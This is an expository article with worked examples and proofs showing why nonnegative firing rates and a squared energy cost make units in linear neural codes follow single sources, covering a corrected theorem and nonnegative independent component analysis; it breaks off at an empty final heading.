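# Why nonnegative activity and an energy cost make single units follow single variables

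## Why a linear code does not by itself give units a meaning

A neural code is the rule that relates variables in the world to the activity of a population of neurons. Researchers apply the same idea to artificial neural networks, where the activity is the set of numbers in a hidden layer. Some neurons precisely follow one variable, such as the animal's own position or the orientation of a visual edge, while many others respond to several variables at once. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that studies of artificial networks have found both kinds of unit too.

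Without constraints on its activity, a population of neurons can carry several variables even if no single unit stands for any particular one. One explanation for why some units do follow single variables is that firing rates cannot fall below zero and activity uses energy. Under those constraints, and with suitable data, carrying several variables takes the least energy when each unit carries only one.

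Efficient coding, which explains neural activity as an economical way to carry information, goes back to the psychologist Fred Attneave in 1954 and the physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that sensory relays recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Under his simplifying assumptions, this meant using the code with "the smallest average expenditure of impulses". In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) thought he had put too much weight on compression and on economy in neuron numbers. The general approach survived, and in *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) still list an energy limit on the average spike count among the constraints such a theory can impose.

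### Sources, units and offsets

A *source* is one of the underlying variables that generate the data, such as position or colour. A *unit* is one neuron, biological or artificial, or one coordinate of a hidden layer. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, connect the two with a *linear code*:

z = Ms + b

Suppose that z = Ms + b, where s is the list of source values, z is the list of unit activities, M is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called *offsets*. Each unit's activity is then a sum of the sources, weighted by that unit's row of M, plus the unit's own offset. A downstream linear *read-out*, Wz + c, recovers the sources, where W is another matrix of weights and c is another list of constants. The recovery is exact when WM is the identity matrix and c = −Wb, which cancels the contribution of the offsets. This model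 is deliberately simple, since real neurons are generally not linear.

Suppose two units encode two sources, where s₁ is how far to the right an object lies and s₂ is how red it is. The sources are independent, and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The obvious code gives each source its own unit. We can rotate that code by about 37 degrees and rotate the read-out to match. All offsets are zero for now.

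| | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | s₁ | 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ |
| Unit 2 | s₂ | 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ |
| Read-out of s₁ | z₁ | 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ |
| Read-out of s₂ | z₂ | −0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ |
| Total variance of the units | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum of squared weights in M | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squared weights in W | 2 | 2 |

The first unit of the rotated code becomes more active when the object moves right and less active when it gets redder, and there is no everyday word for that combination. The read-out still recovers s₁, because substituting the two activities into 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ cancels the s₂ terms and leaves 0.64s₁ + 0.36s₁. The rotated code loses no information, and the three totals at the bottom of the table are the same for both codes.

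### Rotational freedom

The choice of 37 degrees and two units is arbitrary. The transpose of any rotation matrix O undoes it, OᵀO = I, a standard fact of linear algebra that Shlens (2014) uses throughout *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*. Reflections also have this property, and everything below covers them. We can replace M by OM and W by WOᵀ, and check each quantity in turn.

The part of the read-out that depends on the sources becomes WOᵀOMs, which still equals WMs because OᵀO is the identity. The rotated code can have any offset, because the constant c in the read-out can absorb it.

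The rotation does not change the units' total variance. If the sources have covariance matrix C, the units have covariance MCMᵀ, and their total variance is its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. After the rotation, the total variance is the trace of OMCMᵀOᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so this equals the trace of OᵀOMCMᵀ, which is the trace of MCMᵀ because OᵀO is the identity. This holds for any C, even if the sources are correlated.

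Replacing M with OM and W with WOᵀ leaves the sum of squared weights in each matrix unchanged, because OᵀO is the identity. For M, this sum is the trace of MᵀM. For OM, it is the trace of MᵀOᵀOM, which reduces to the trace of MᵀM. For the read-out, the trace of WOᵀOWᵀ reduces to the trace of WWᵀ in the same way.

This *rotational freedom* means that we can rotate a code and its read-out together without changing the output or the cost. Each data point is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A rotation turns the whole cloud of points, preserving the distances between them, while the axes stay fixed. What each unit does therefore depends entirely on how the cloud happens to be oriented relative to the axes.

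Linear autoencoders can have even more freedom than this. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studies these networks, which compress their input into a hidden layer and then reconstruct it. Without a penalty on the weights, any invertible matrix G can replace O if its inverse is applied to the read-out, so the hidden layer can be stretched and sheared as well as rotated. A penalty on the squared weights leaves only the rotations. For example, if one hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, multiplying the first by g and the second by 1/g makes the total squared weight g² + 1/g², which is smallest when g is 1 or −1. With more units, a matrix and its inverse have the smallest total of squared entries when the matrix is orthogonal.

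The paper by Kunin and colleagues grew out of an earlier report that a trained linear autoencoder recovers the principal directions of its data (the directions of greatest variance), which the larger freedom should rule out. They read the code and found that the training had included an ordinary squared weight penalty. This penalty makes the principal directions recoverable, but only by computing the singular vectors of the decoder matrix after training. The hidden units themselves are still at an arbitrary rotation.

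Adding layers does not help either. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) describes the same symmetry in linear networks of any depth with a squared penalty on every layer. One can insert a separate rotation between each pair of neighbouring layers without changing the loss.

An outside observer who has only the variances and covariances of the data faces a similar obstacle. Shlens splits the matrix that mixes the sources into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. If the sources are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the data's covariance doesn't depend on the first rotation, so only the stretch and the second rotation can be recovered from it. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, has to find the first rotation using the stronger assumption that the sources are statistically independent.

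Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, note that a rotation can scramble every neuron's tuning curve (its response as a function of the stimulus) without changing task performance. The rotation also preserves representational similarity, the set of dot products between the population's responses to different stimuli. If nothing else constrained the code, the activity of single neurons would be a poor guide to what their population does.

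### Aligned and mixed codes

A code is *aligned* when each unit depends on at most one source, so that every row of M has at most one nonzero entry. Otherwise it is *mixed*. In the example, the original code is aligned and the rotated one is mixed. Whittington and colleagues call an aligned code disentangled, and Dorrell and colleagues call it modular.

Suppose the rotation in the example runs through a full circle. The code is aligned at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where the units at most swap sources or change sign, and it is mixed at every other angle. All these codes have the same output, total variance and sum of squared weights. A training procedure that depends only on those quantities does not favor the four aligned angles, so it is very unlikely to end at one of them.

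The definition requires each unit in an aligned code to follow a single source, but several units may follow the same source. Whittington and colleagues give the example of replacing a unit with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original output and has a quarter of the original squared activity, so both totals stay the same. The total squared weight is also unchanged, so the duplication does not increase the costs. Some stricter definitions of disentanglement allow only one unit per source, and popular metrics based on that idea would give the four-copy code a lower score. The looser definition is also more practical because a source such as location on a floor has two dimensions and needs at least two units to represent it linearly.

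### What activity and weights cost

The *activity cost* is the mean squared activity, summed over units. When the sources have mean zero, as they do in the example, it splits into two parts:

activity cost = total variance of the units + sum of the squared offsets

The *weight cost* is the sum of squared connection weights. It mainly keeps activity from shrinking to zero. Without it, one could divide M and b by ten and multiply W by ten, which leaves the output unchanged but cuts the activity cost to a hundredth, and repeat this forever. The weight cost prevents this because each repetition increases the squared read-out weights a hundredfold. Dorrell and colleagues minimise the sum of the two costs, with a constant that sets how much squared weights count relative to squared activity. They require exact recovery of the sources and nonnegative activity.

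A firing rate cannot be negative because it is a number of spikes per second. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, note that spikes and large synaptic connections use a lot of energy. Physiologists disagree about how much energy each uses. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* cites theoretical budgets in which nearly half of a neuron's energy goes on restoring ion gradients after action potentials and about a third on restoring them after excitatory postsynaptic potentials. It also cites measurements indicating that spikes use much less energy than this, with sodium entry only 25% above the theoretical minimum. Another review, *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, treats synaptic transmission as the main energy-consuming process. This evidence justifies some penalty on both activity and connections,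 but not a squared one. Under a squared penalty, a neuron that fires twice as fast is penalized four times as much, which nothing in these budgets implies. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington say they use the squared measure for mathematical convenience.

Artificial networks have close analogues of nonnegative activity and an energy cost. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps activity nonnegative by replacing negative values with zero. Weight decay, a routine part of training, penalizes squared weights. An explicit penalty on activity is less common in machine learning, but Whittington and colleagues add one to the training loss in their experiments.

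### Why neither constraint is enough alone

Suppose first that activity has a squared energy cost but may be negative. Any offset would add to the cost, so the best offset is zero and the cost is the total variance, which a rotation does not change. The original and rotated codes also have the same cost for each object the population represents, not merely on average, because for any pattern of activity z, the squared length of Oz is zᵀOᵀOz, which is the squared length of z. In Whittington and Dorrell's terms, an energy cost breaks the symmetry of scale, because scaling the activity changes the cost, but a squared cost leaves the symmetry of rotation intact. This is specific to the squared cost, and other measures, such as the sum of absolute values, can distinguish one orientation from another even without nonnegativity.

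Now suppose that activity must be nonnegative but costs nothing. In the rotated code the first unit reaches its lowest value, −1.4, when the object is as far left and as red as possible. The second unit reaches −1.4 when the object is as far left and as little red as possible. Add an offset of 1.4 to both and neither ever drops below zero. The read-out needs only new constants, −1.96 for s₁ and −0.28 for s₂, and it recovers both sources exactly as before. The same repair works at any angle and for any sources with a limited range, so nonnegativity by itself excludes no orientation. (An offset is not the only way to keep activity above zero, since a rectified code can split a signal's positive and negative parts between two units, but such a code is no longer linear.)

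When activity must be nonnegative and has an energy cost, each unit needs an offset large enough to keep its activity from falling below zero. The energy cost increases with the square of that offset, so the total cost depends on the code's orientation.

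## The proof for independent sources

The two-unit example shows how strongly the activity cost depends on a code's orientation. Its two sources are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/3. After a rotation by an angle t, the activities of the two units are:

z₁ = s₁ cos t − s₂ sin t + b₁

z₂ = s₁ sin t + s₂ cos t + b₂

Suppose t is between 0 and 90 degrees. Without its offset, unit 1 would be lowest when s₁ is −1 and s₂ is 1, at −(cos t + sin t). Unit 2 would reach the same low point when both sources are −1. The sources are independent, so every combination of their values can occur, including these two. Each unit therefore needs an offset of at least cos t + sin t, and a larger one would only waste energy. The square of this offset is 1 + sin 2t. At other angles some signs change, and an absolute value takes care of them. Adding the two squared offsets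 to the total variance of 2/3 gives:

activity cost = 2/3 + 2(1 + |sin 2t|) = 8/3 + 2|sin 2t|

| Angle t | Offset of each unit | Sum of squared offsets | Total variance | Activity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 5° | 1.08 | 2.35 | 0.67 | 3.01 |
| 15° | 1.22 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| 37° | 1.40 | 3.92 | 0.67 | 4.59 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 4.67 |

The total variance is the same at every angle, so the offsets account for the whole difference in energy use. The 37-degree code, which earlier looked as good as the aligned one, now uses 72% more than the aligned code. The worst rotation, 45 degrees, uses 75% more.

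Near an aligned angle, the cost rises almost linearly as the code rotates. Turning the code by one degree adds 0.07, or 2.6%, and turning it by two degrees adds about twice as much. The graph of the cost has a sharp corner at each of the four aligned angles, whereas at a smooth minimum such small rotations would barely raise it.

Whittington and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. If each axis of a graph shows one unit's activity, the possible activities fill a square with sides of length 2. The offsets move this square into the quadrant where both activities are nonnegative, and the sum of squared offsets is the squared distance from the origin to the square's center. An upright square fits into the corner of the quadrant with its center at (1, 1). A square rotated 45 degrees is wider along both axes, so its center must be farther out, at (1.41, 1.41).

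### Why mixing costs energy

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to any number of sources and units. There are k independent sources, each with mean zero, variance σ² and values from −a to a. Their distribution does not have to be uniform. The code is linear, z = Ms + b, where Mⱼᵢ is the weight of source i in unit j. Every unit's activity must be nonnegative, and the total variance of the units must equal a fixed positive number V, which rules out saving energy by keeping every unit at zero. Under these conditions, every code with the lowest activity cost is aligned.

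The proof starts by splitting the activity cost into total variance and squared offsets. The total variance is V for every code, so codes can differ only in their offsets:

activity cost = V + Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here Σⱼ is a sum over all units. The next step is to find the smallest offset that each unit can have. Source i contributes Mⱼᵢsᵢ to the activity of unit j. The range of the source is symmetric, so the lowest value of this contribution is −a|Mⱼᵢ| whether the weight is positive or negative. Independent sources can all reach their lowest contributions at the same time, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima. Staying nonnegative therefore requires:

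bⱼ ≥ a Σᵢ |Mⱼᵢ|

This inequality holds with equality in a code that uses the least energy. If a unit's offset were larger than necessary by p, its square would be larger by p² + 2pa Σᵢ |Mⱼᵢ|, and reducing p to zero would save that energy without breaking any constraint.

Now square the smallest offset. The square of a sum contains the square of each term, a²Mⱼᵢ², and also a product for each pair of different terms, a²|Mⱼᵢ||Mⱼₗ|. The squares add up to something already known. The variances of independent sources add, so the variance of unit j is σ² Σᵢ Mⱼᵢ². The sum of all the squared weights in M must then be V/σ², and the squares contribute a²V/σ² to the cost. This leaves the products, or *cross terms*:

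activity cost = (1 + a²/σ²)V + a²X

X is the sum of |Mⱼᵢ||Mⱼₗ| over all units j and all ordered pairs of different sources i and l. The first part of the cost is the same for every code the theorem allows. X cannot be negative, and it is zero only if no unit has two nonzero weights, which is the definition of an aligned code. Aligned codes with total variance V exist, so the minimum cost is (1 + a²/σ²)V, and only aligned codes reach it. In the two-unit example this minimum is (1 + 3) × 2/3, or 8/3, and the cross terms add up to 2|sin 2t|.

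The cross terms arise because a mixed unit adds its sources' offsets before squaring, while the offsets of separate units are squared individually. Two units with offsets of 1 contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the energy. One unit that carries both sources at the same strength needs an offset of 2 and contributes 4. Mixing adds no cross terms to the variance, because the variance of a sum of independent sources is the sum of their variances. Dorrell and colleagues introduce their more general theorem by comparing one mixed unit with the two aligned units that could replace it.

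The extra energy a mixed code uses depends on the ratio r = a²/σ². With two sources, the 45-degree code uses (1 + 2r)/(1 + r) times as much energy as the aligned code. An evenly spread source has r = 3, which gives the 75% increase found above. The smallest possible r is 1, for a source that takes only the values −a and a, and the mixed code then uses 50% more energy. A source that seldom comes near its extremes has a large r, and the extra energy approaches 100% as r grows.

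Mixing more sources uses more energy. With eight evenly spread sources and eight units, a mixed code can give every source a weight of 1/√8 or −1/√8 in every unit, with the signs chosen so that the code is a rotation of the aligned one. Each unit then needs an offset of √8. The squared offsets sum to 64, compared with 8 for the aligned code, and the total variance is 8/3 in both cases, so the mixed code uses 6.25 times as much energy.

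In this proof, independence lets the variances add and ensures that all the sources can take their worst values for a unit at once. The unit's activity must never be negative, so its offset must be large enough for this worst case. A uniformly distributed source has a one in a hundred chance of falling in the 1% of its range nearest a given extreme. For a unit that mixes ten such sources, the chance that all ten are this close to their worst values at once is one in 10²⁰, but the offset must still allow for it. No real data set would contain such a moment, so the theorem overstates the energy needed to mix many sources when activity has to be nonnegative only for the data that occur. The later theorem by Dorrell and colleagues uses the extremes of a finite sample instead, and it also covers dependent sources.

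### Codes that drop a source

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the code represents every source. The variance constraint requires only that the units vary, so a code can satisfy it by representing one source strongly and leaving out the others.

In the two-unit example, suppose the first unit's activity is √2 s₁ + √2 and the second unit is silent. The total variance is 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as before. The squared offset is 2, so the activity cost is 8/3, the same as for the aligned code that carries both sources. This code is also aligned, since no unit depends on two sources. But no read-out could recover the object's color from it.

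This happens because only V remains in the cost once the cross terms are zero, and V doesn't depend on how the code divides its variance among the sources. Whittington and colleagues describe the variance constraint as a way to make the code retain "some information" about the sources, and it doesn't guarantee more than that. Theorem 1 therefore explains why a unit should not mix sources, but not why the code should represent all of them.

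### Exact reconstruction

In Theorem 2, that reason is the population's task of reproducing a set of observed data, x = Ds, in which a matrix D has mixed the sources. A linear read-out must recover the data without error, so x = Wz + c, and the sum of squared read-out weights must equal a fixed number K. These two requirements replace the fixed variance. The assumptions about the sources are the same as before, and the code is again linear and nonnegative.

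The theorem also requires the columns of D to be orthogonal and to have the same length, d. D therefore stretches every direction in the space of sources by a factor of d, and all k of its singular values equal d. The data are then a scaled and rotated copy of the sources, possibly in a space with more dimensions.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the activity cost:

activity cost ≥ (σ² + a²)k²d²/K

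Here each of the k sources has variance σ² and largest value a, d is the common singular value of D, and K is the sum of squared read-out weights. Only aligned codes can reach the bound.

The derivation starts by substituting the code into the read-out, x = Wz + c. The result must equal Ds for all values of the sources, so WM = D and c = −Wb. Since D has k independent columns, M must too. A code that dropped a source would give M a column of zeros, so it could not reconstruct x exactly.

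The next step relates the size of M to the size of W. Suppose M stretches k perpendicular directions in the space of sources by the factors λ₁, …, λₖ, which are its singular values. The read-out must undo each stretch and then apply the factor d. The smallest read-out that can do this is DM⁺, where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, the smallest matrix that undoes M. Its squared weights sum to d²(1/λ₁² + … + 1/λₖ²). Any other read-out with WM = D has additional weights that act only on patterns of activity that Ms never produces, and these can only increase the total. Therefore:

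K ≥ d² Σᵢ 1/λᵢ²

The squared weights in M sum to Σᵢ λᵢ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of Σᵢ λᵢ² and Σᵢ 1/λᵢ² is at least k². For two sources this is easy to check by hand, because the product is 2 + λ₁²/λ₂² + λ₂²/λ₁², and a positive number plus its reciprocal is never less than 2. Combining the two inequalities gives:

Σᵢ λᵢ² ≥ k²d²/K

So the code cannot shrink below a certain size. A fainter code would need stronger read-out weights, and K limits those.

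The rest follows the proof of Theorem 1. With the smallest possible offsets, the activity cost is (σ² + a²) times the sum of squared weights in M, plus a²X. The sum of squared weights is at least k²d²/K and the cross terms are at least zero, which gives the bound.

A lower bound is a minimum only if some code reaches it. Let unit i carry only source i, with a weight of λ = d√(k/K) and an offset of aλ, and let any remaining units stay silent. The squared weights in M sum to kλ² = k²d²/K. The smallest read-out has squared weights that sum to kd²/λ², which is K, as the theorem requires. There are no cross terms, so the code reaches the bound. Any other code with the lowest cost must also have no cross terms and equal values of λᵢ, so it must be aligned, and its squared weights must have the same sum for every source. Several units may still carry the same source.

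In the example, the data are the two sources themselves, so d = 1, k = 2 and K = 2. The bound is (1/3 + 1) × 4/2 = 8/3, which equals the cost of the aligned code in the table.

In the same example, the read-out penalizes a code that nearly drops a source. Suppose one unit encodes s₁ with a squared weight of 1.9 and another encodes s₂ with a squared weight of 0.1. The total variance is 2/3 and the activity cost is 8/3, so under Theorem 1 this unbalanced code is as good as any. But the read-out has to amplify the weak signal for color, so its squared weights sum to 1/1.9 + 1/0.1, or about 10.5, compared with 2 for the balanced code.

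Fixing K is somewhat artificial, since neither a brain nor a training procedure fixes the total squared weight. The result also holds if large weights are penalized instead. Suppose the total cost is the activity cost plus βK, where β is the penalty per unit of squared read-out weight. For every K the total is at least (σ² + a²)k²d²/K + βK. The first term falls as K grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The minimum total cost is therefore 2kd√(β(σ² + a²)), half from activity and half from weights. Changing β changes how strongly the units respond, but the best code is aligned for any positive β.

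Whittington and colleagues point out that the columns of D are approximately orthogonal if D is a random matrix and there are many more measurements than sources. With m measurements, the cosine of the angle between two random columns is typically around 1/√m, which is about 0.03 for a thousand measurements. This argument requires the mixing to be random. If two sources affect the data in similar ways, for example, their columns overlap however many measurements there are. Dorrell and colleagues derive the condition for such cases in *Convex Efficient Coding*.

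### The error in the published theorem

The version of Theorem 2 published at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations left out two of the conditions given above. It required the sum of squared read-out weights to be finite rather than fixed, and it did not require the code to be linear in the sources. Jacob Zavatone-Veth, a theoretical neuroscientist, found the error in the proof. Whittington and colleagues later posted a corrected version, in which they thanked him.

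If the read-out weights only have to be finite, no code has the lowest energy. As when weights are not penalized, the code can always be made fainter and its read-out stronger. The squared weights grow but stay finite, and the activity cost gets arbitrarily close to zero. It never reaches zero, because a silent population cannot reproduce the data. A theorem about the lowest-energy codes would then apply to no codes. An upper limit on the weights would prevent this, since the bound is lowest when K is as large as the limit allows. The published proof set the sum equal to K, so the mistake affected the wording of the theorem more than the argument.

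The missing linearity condition was more serious. The published argument for linearity started from exact reconstruction, x = Wz + c. Applying the pseudoinverse of W to both sides was supposed to give z = W⁺(x − c). Since x is linear in the sources, z would then have to be linear too.

This step fails if some patterns of activity don't affect the read-out. Suppose two units represent one source s between −1 and 1, with activities 1 + s and 1 − s, and the read-out is half the difference between them. The read-out returns s exactly, but the formula in the proof gives activities of s and −s, which are sometimes negative. The formula loses the offset of 1 that both units share, because the offset cancels when one activity is subtracted from the other.

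The shared amount can also vary with s. If the 1 in both activities is replaced with any function of s that is never smaller than |s|, both units stay nonnegative and the read-out is still exact, but the code is generally no longer linear. The proof's formula for the offsets does not apply to such a code, so the proof does not rule out a code that is both mixed and low in energy. The corrected version gives an example, a mixed code made of rectified units that reaches the lowest possible energy. The theorem therefore has to assume that the code is linear, and the proof is valid under that assumption when K is fixed.

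When the number of units equals the number of sources, k, exact reconstruction implies that the activities are linear in the sources. The data vary in k independent directions, and a read-out from k units can reproduce them all only if every change in activity changes its output. The activities are then a linear function of the data, and so of the sources. In this case, every aligned code has exactly one unit for each source.

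Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use this fact to prove a similar theorem about networks that learn to classify. Their sources are nonnegative, and within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions. The network receives an invertible, possibly nonlinear transformation of the sources. If it predicts the class probabilities perfectly and has as many units as sources, its activities must be a linear function of the sources, z = Ms. Because the sources have no upper limit, a negative weight would make a unit's activity negative for some source values, so all the weights must be zero or positive.

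From there the calculation is nearly the same as in Theorem 1. Zhou and Klindt fix the average variance within classes at a value again called V here, and split the activity cost into this variance and the squared mean activity within each class. A unit with positive weights on two sources has a mean that is the sum of two positive parts, so its square includes a positive cross term. The mean plays the role that the offset had in Theorem 1. An exponential source has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so in an aligned code the variance and the squared means each contribute V to the activity cost. The total, 2V, is the minimum, and only aligned codes reach it. The theorem fixes the variance, as Theorem 1 does, but the code cannot drop a source, because the network cannot produce the correct class probabilities without all of them.

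## The same idea in nonnegative independent component analysis

Twenty years before Whittington and colleagues published their theorems, signal-processing researchers had already used nonnegativity to remove rotational freedom. They wanted to recover individual signals from recordings in which several overlapped, and were not concerned with energy.

### Whitening leaves a rotation

Independent component analysis tries to recover k independent sources s from data x = Ds, where the mixing matrix D is unknown. Following one conversation among several at a party is a problem of this kind. As Forré (2026) explains in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, some ambiguity is unavoidable. The data stay the same if we reorder the sources and the columns of D together, or double a source and halve its column. Since the scale of a source is arbitrary, we can assume that each source has a variance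 of 1.

A common first step is to *whiten* the data, which means multiplying them by a matrix F, computed from their covariance, so that the signals h = Fx are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The sources also have these properties, so the covariance of h is FD(FD)ᵀ, which whitening makes the identity matrix. If there are as many whitened signals as sources, FD must be orthogonal, so h is a rotated copy of the sources, whichever invertible matrix D was.

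Covariances do not determine this last rotation. The usual solution, which Yuan (2009) describes in *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, is to look for the least Gaussian outputs. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian outputs should be the unmixed ones. One measure of how far a signal is from Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a signal with mean zero is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of zero. A uniformly distributed source with variance 1 has a kurtosis of −1.2, while an equal mixture of two such sources has a kurtosis of −0.6. Pushing the kurtosis of the outputs away from zero will therefore undo the mixing.

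The method fails if more than one source is Gaussian. Independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation.

### Plumbley's theorem

Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, found a condition that identifies the rotation from the signs of the outputs alone. It applies to sources that are never negative, such as the concentrations of odorants in the air. A nonnegative source s is *well grounded* if it takes values arbitrarily close to zero with positive probability, meaning that P(s < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0.

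Suppose the k sources are independent, nonnegative and well grounded, each with variance 1. Rotating the whitened data h by an orthogonal matrix O gives k outputs, z = Oh. By the theorem, these outputs are nonnegative with probability 1 if and only if they are the sources in some order.

The outputs can also be written as z = Qs, where Q = OFD, so z is a linear code with no offset. Q is orthogonal because O and FD are orthogonal.

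Nonnegative sources are never Gaussian, since a Gaussian variable is sometimes negative. Ordinary independent component analysis could therefore also separate them, given enough data. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017) say in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* that using the fact that sources are nonnegative may lead to simpler and more efficient algorithms. They also note that D may have negative entries, so one source can cancel part of another, as a shadow does in an image.

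Ordinary methods often subtract the mean from the data before whitening. Here that would remove the information the theorem relies on. A source spread evenly between 0 and 1 would become a variable between −0.5 and 0.5, which is negative half of the time. No rotation of such data could be nonnegative, because a variable with a mean of zero must sometimes be negative unless it is constant. One can still compute F from the covariance, which does not depend on the mean, but one must apply it to the original data.

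### The proof

One direction is immediate, since reordering nonnegative sources leaves them nonnegative. The other takes two steps.

The first step shows that a negative entry in Q would sometimes make an output negative. Suppose source i has a weight of −w in some output, where w is positive. The source varies, so it exceeds some positive number c with positive probability. Every other source is well grounded, so it falls below any positive δ with positive probability. Because the sources are independent, all of this happens at once with positive probability. Then source i lowers the output by more than wc, and the other k − 1 sources together raise it by less than (k − 1)δ, because no entry of an orthogonal matrix is larger than 1. If δ is at most wc/(k − 1), the output is negative. So if the outputs are never negative, Q has no negative entries.

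The second step shows that an orthogonal matrix without negative entries must be a permutation matrix, which only changes the order of the sources. Any two rows of Q are perpendicular, so the products of their entries in each column add up to zero. None of these products is negative, so each must be zero, and no column can have a nonzero entry in both rows. Each column therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Because Q is invertible, it has no column or row of zeros, so each column has exactly one nonzero entry, and these k entries are in k different rows. Each row has length 1 and no negative entries, so its only nonzero entry is 1.

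In *Theorems on Positive Data* (2008), Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues quote a more general lemma by Henryk Minc, which doesn't require the matrix to be orthogonal. It states that if a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse, it can only reorder and rescale the variables. This includes every nonnegative orthogonal matrix, because its inverse is its transpose, which is also nonnegative.

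The second step would not work without whitening. The outputs s₁ + s₂ and s₂ are never negative, even though the first mixes two sources. Whitening rules them out because they are correlated, and no rotation of whitened data can produce correlated outputs. Independence also matters. Laurberg and colleagues give an orthogonal matrix with negative entries that keeps certain dependent data nonnegative, even though every variable in the data reaches zero.

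### How often an output becomes negative

Take two independent sources, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rotate them by an angle t:

z₁ = s₁ cos t − s₂ sin t

z₂ = s₁ sin t + s₂ cos t

These sources have a variance of 1/12 rather than 1, but multiplying both by the same positive number does not change any signs. For angles between 0 and 45 degrees, z₂ is never negative, and z₁ is negative when s₁ < s₂ tan t. On a graph of the two sources, the points that satisfy this inequality form a triangle whose area, ½ tan t, is the probability of a negative output. This probability is about 0.09 at 10 degrees and about 0.009 at 1 degree, so a thousand samples at 1 degree would include roughly nine negative outputs.

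Plumbley suggested the theorem might be particularly useful for sparse sources, which are often at or near zero. Suppose each source is zero half of the time and evenly spread otherwise. In a quarter of samples, s₁ is zero and s₂ is not, so any rotation between 0 and 90 degrees makes z₁ negative. The probability of a negative output is therefore at least 0.25 even for a very small rotation, and it is 0.27 at 10 degrees.

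### Sources that never reach zero

Now suppose that each source is spread evenly between 1 and 2. These sources are nonnegative but not well grounded. The lowest value of z₁ is cos t − 2 sin t, reached when s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 2. This is negative only if tan t is greater than ½, so every rotation up to 26.6 degrees in either direction keeps both outputs nonnegative. At the edge of that range, one output is proportional to s₁ − ½s₂. An algorithm that checks only the signs would accept this mixture as correct.

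The possible error depends on how close the sources come to zero. For two sources with the same lowest and highest values, a rotation by angle t keeps the outputs nonnegative as long as tan t is no larger than the lowest value divided by the highest. With sources between 0.1 and 1.1, the largest undetected rotation is 5.2 degrees.

If the sources have no upper limit, this ratio is zero and the theorem's conclusion holds even without well-grounded sources. Any negative weight makes an output negative when the source it multiplies is large enough. In practice, negative outputs may be too rare to help. For two exponential sources with a mean of 1, a 10-degree rotation makes an output negative in 15% of samples. Adding 1 to both sources reduces this to 0.14%.

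### Algorithms

Given the theorem, separating the sources amounts to finding a rotation with nonnegative outputs. Plumbley (2003), in *Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis*, measures how far a given rotation is from this goal. Set every negative output to zero and call the result z⁺. Then rotate z⁺ back to get an approximation of the whitened data, Oᵀz⁺. The mean squared error of this approximation is:

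mean of |h − Oᵀz⁺|² = Σⱼ mean of min(0, zⱼ)²

The two sides are equal because h is Oᵀz and a rotation preserves lengths. The error is zero only if the outputs are never negative.

For two evenly spread sources scaled to a variance of 1, a rotation that is off by an angle t of up to 45 degrees gives an error of sin²t tan t. This error is 0.0053 at 10 degrees and 0.0000053 at 1 degree. It almost vanishes well before the rotation is exactly right because small rotations make few outputs negative, and those only slightly. With the sparse sources described above, the error at 1 degree is about 46 times as large, which makes the last part of the search easier.

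Plumbley minimised this error with several algorithms. One was a geodesic search, which follows the shortest paths through the set of rotations so that every step ends at another rotation. He used the algorithms to separate mixed images and analyse musical audio.

Plumbley and Oja (2004), in *A "nonnegative PCA" algorithm for independent component analysis*, proposed a simpler rule that learns from one sample at a time:

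change in O = η z⁺(h − Oᵀz⁺)ᵀ

Here η is a small learning rate. The rule changes each output's weights in proportion to that output's rectified activity and to the reconstruction error. When all the outputs are nonnegative and O is orthogonal, the error is zero and learning stops. Plumbley and Oja conjectured that the rule finds the sources from reasonable starting points, but could not prove this in general. Yuan reports that Mao proved global convergence for this rule under certain assumptions.

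Oja and Plumbley (2004), in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search*, proved convergence for a different algorithm, which moves continuously through the orthogonal matrices in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest. They showed that the error is a Lyapunov function for this process, meaning that it can only decrease along the path, and concluded that the algorithm is guaranteed to find the sources.

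Gradient methods can be slow, so Yuan and Oja developed a faster algorithm that finds one output at a time. Each step removes one more source from the output without bringing back any that earlier steps removed. With k sources, the algorithm needs at most k(k − 1)/2 steps, or 45 for ten sources. The steps require a lot of computation, however, because the amount grows with the square of the number of samples.

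### Networks with local learning rules

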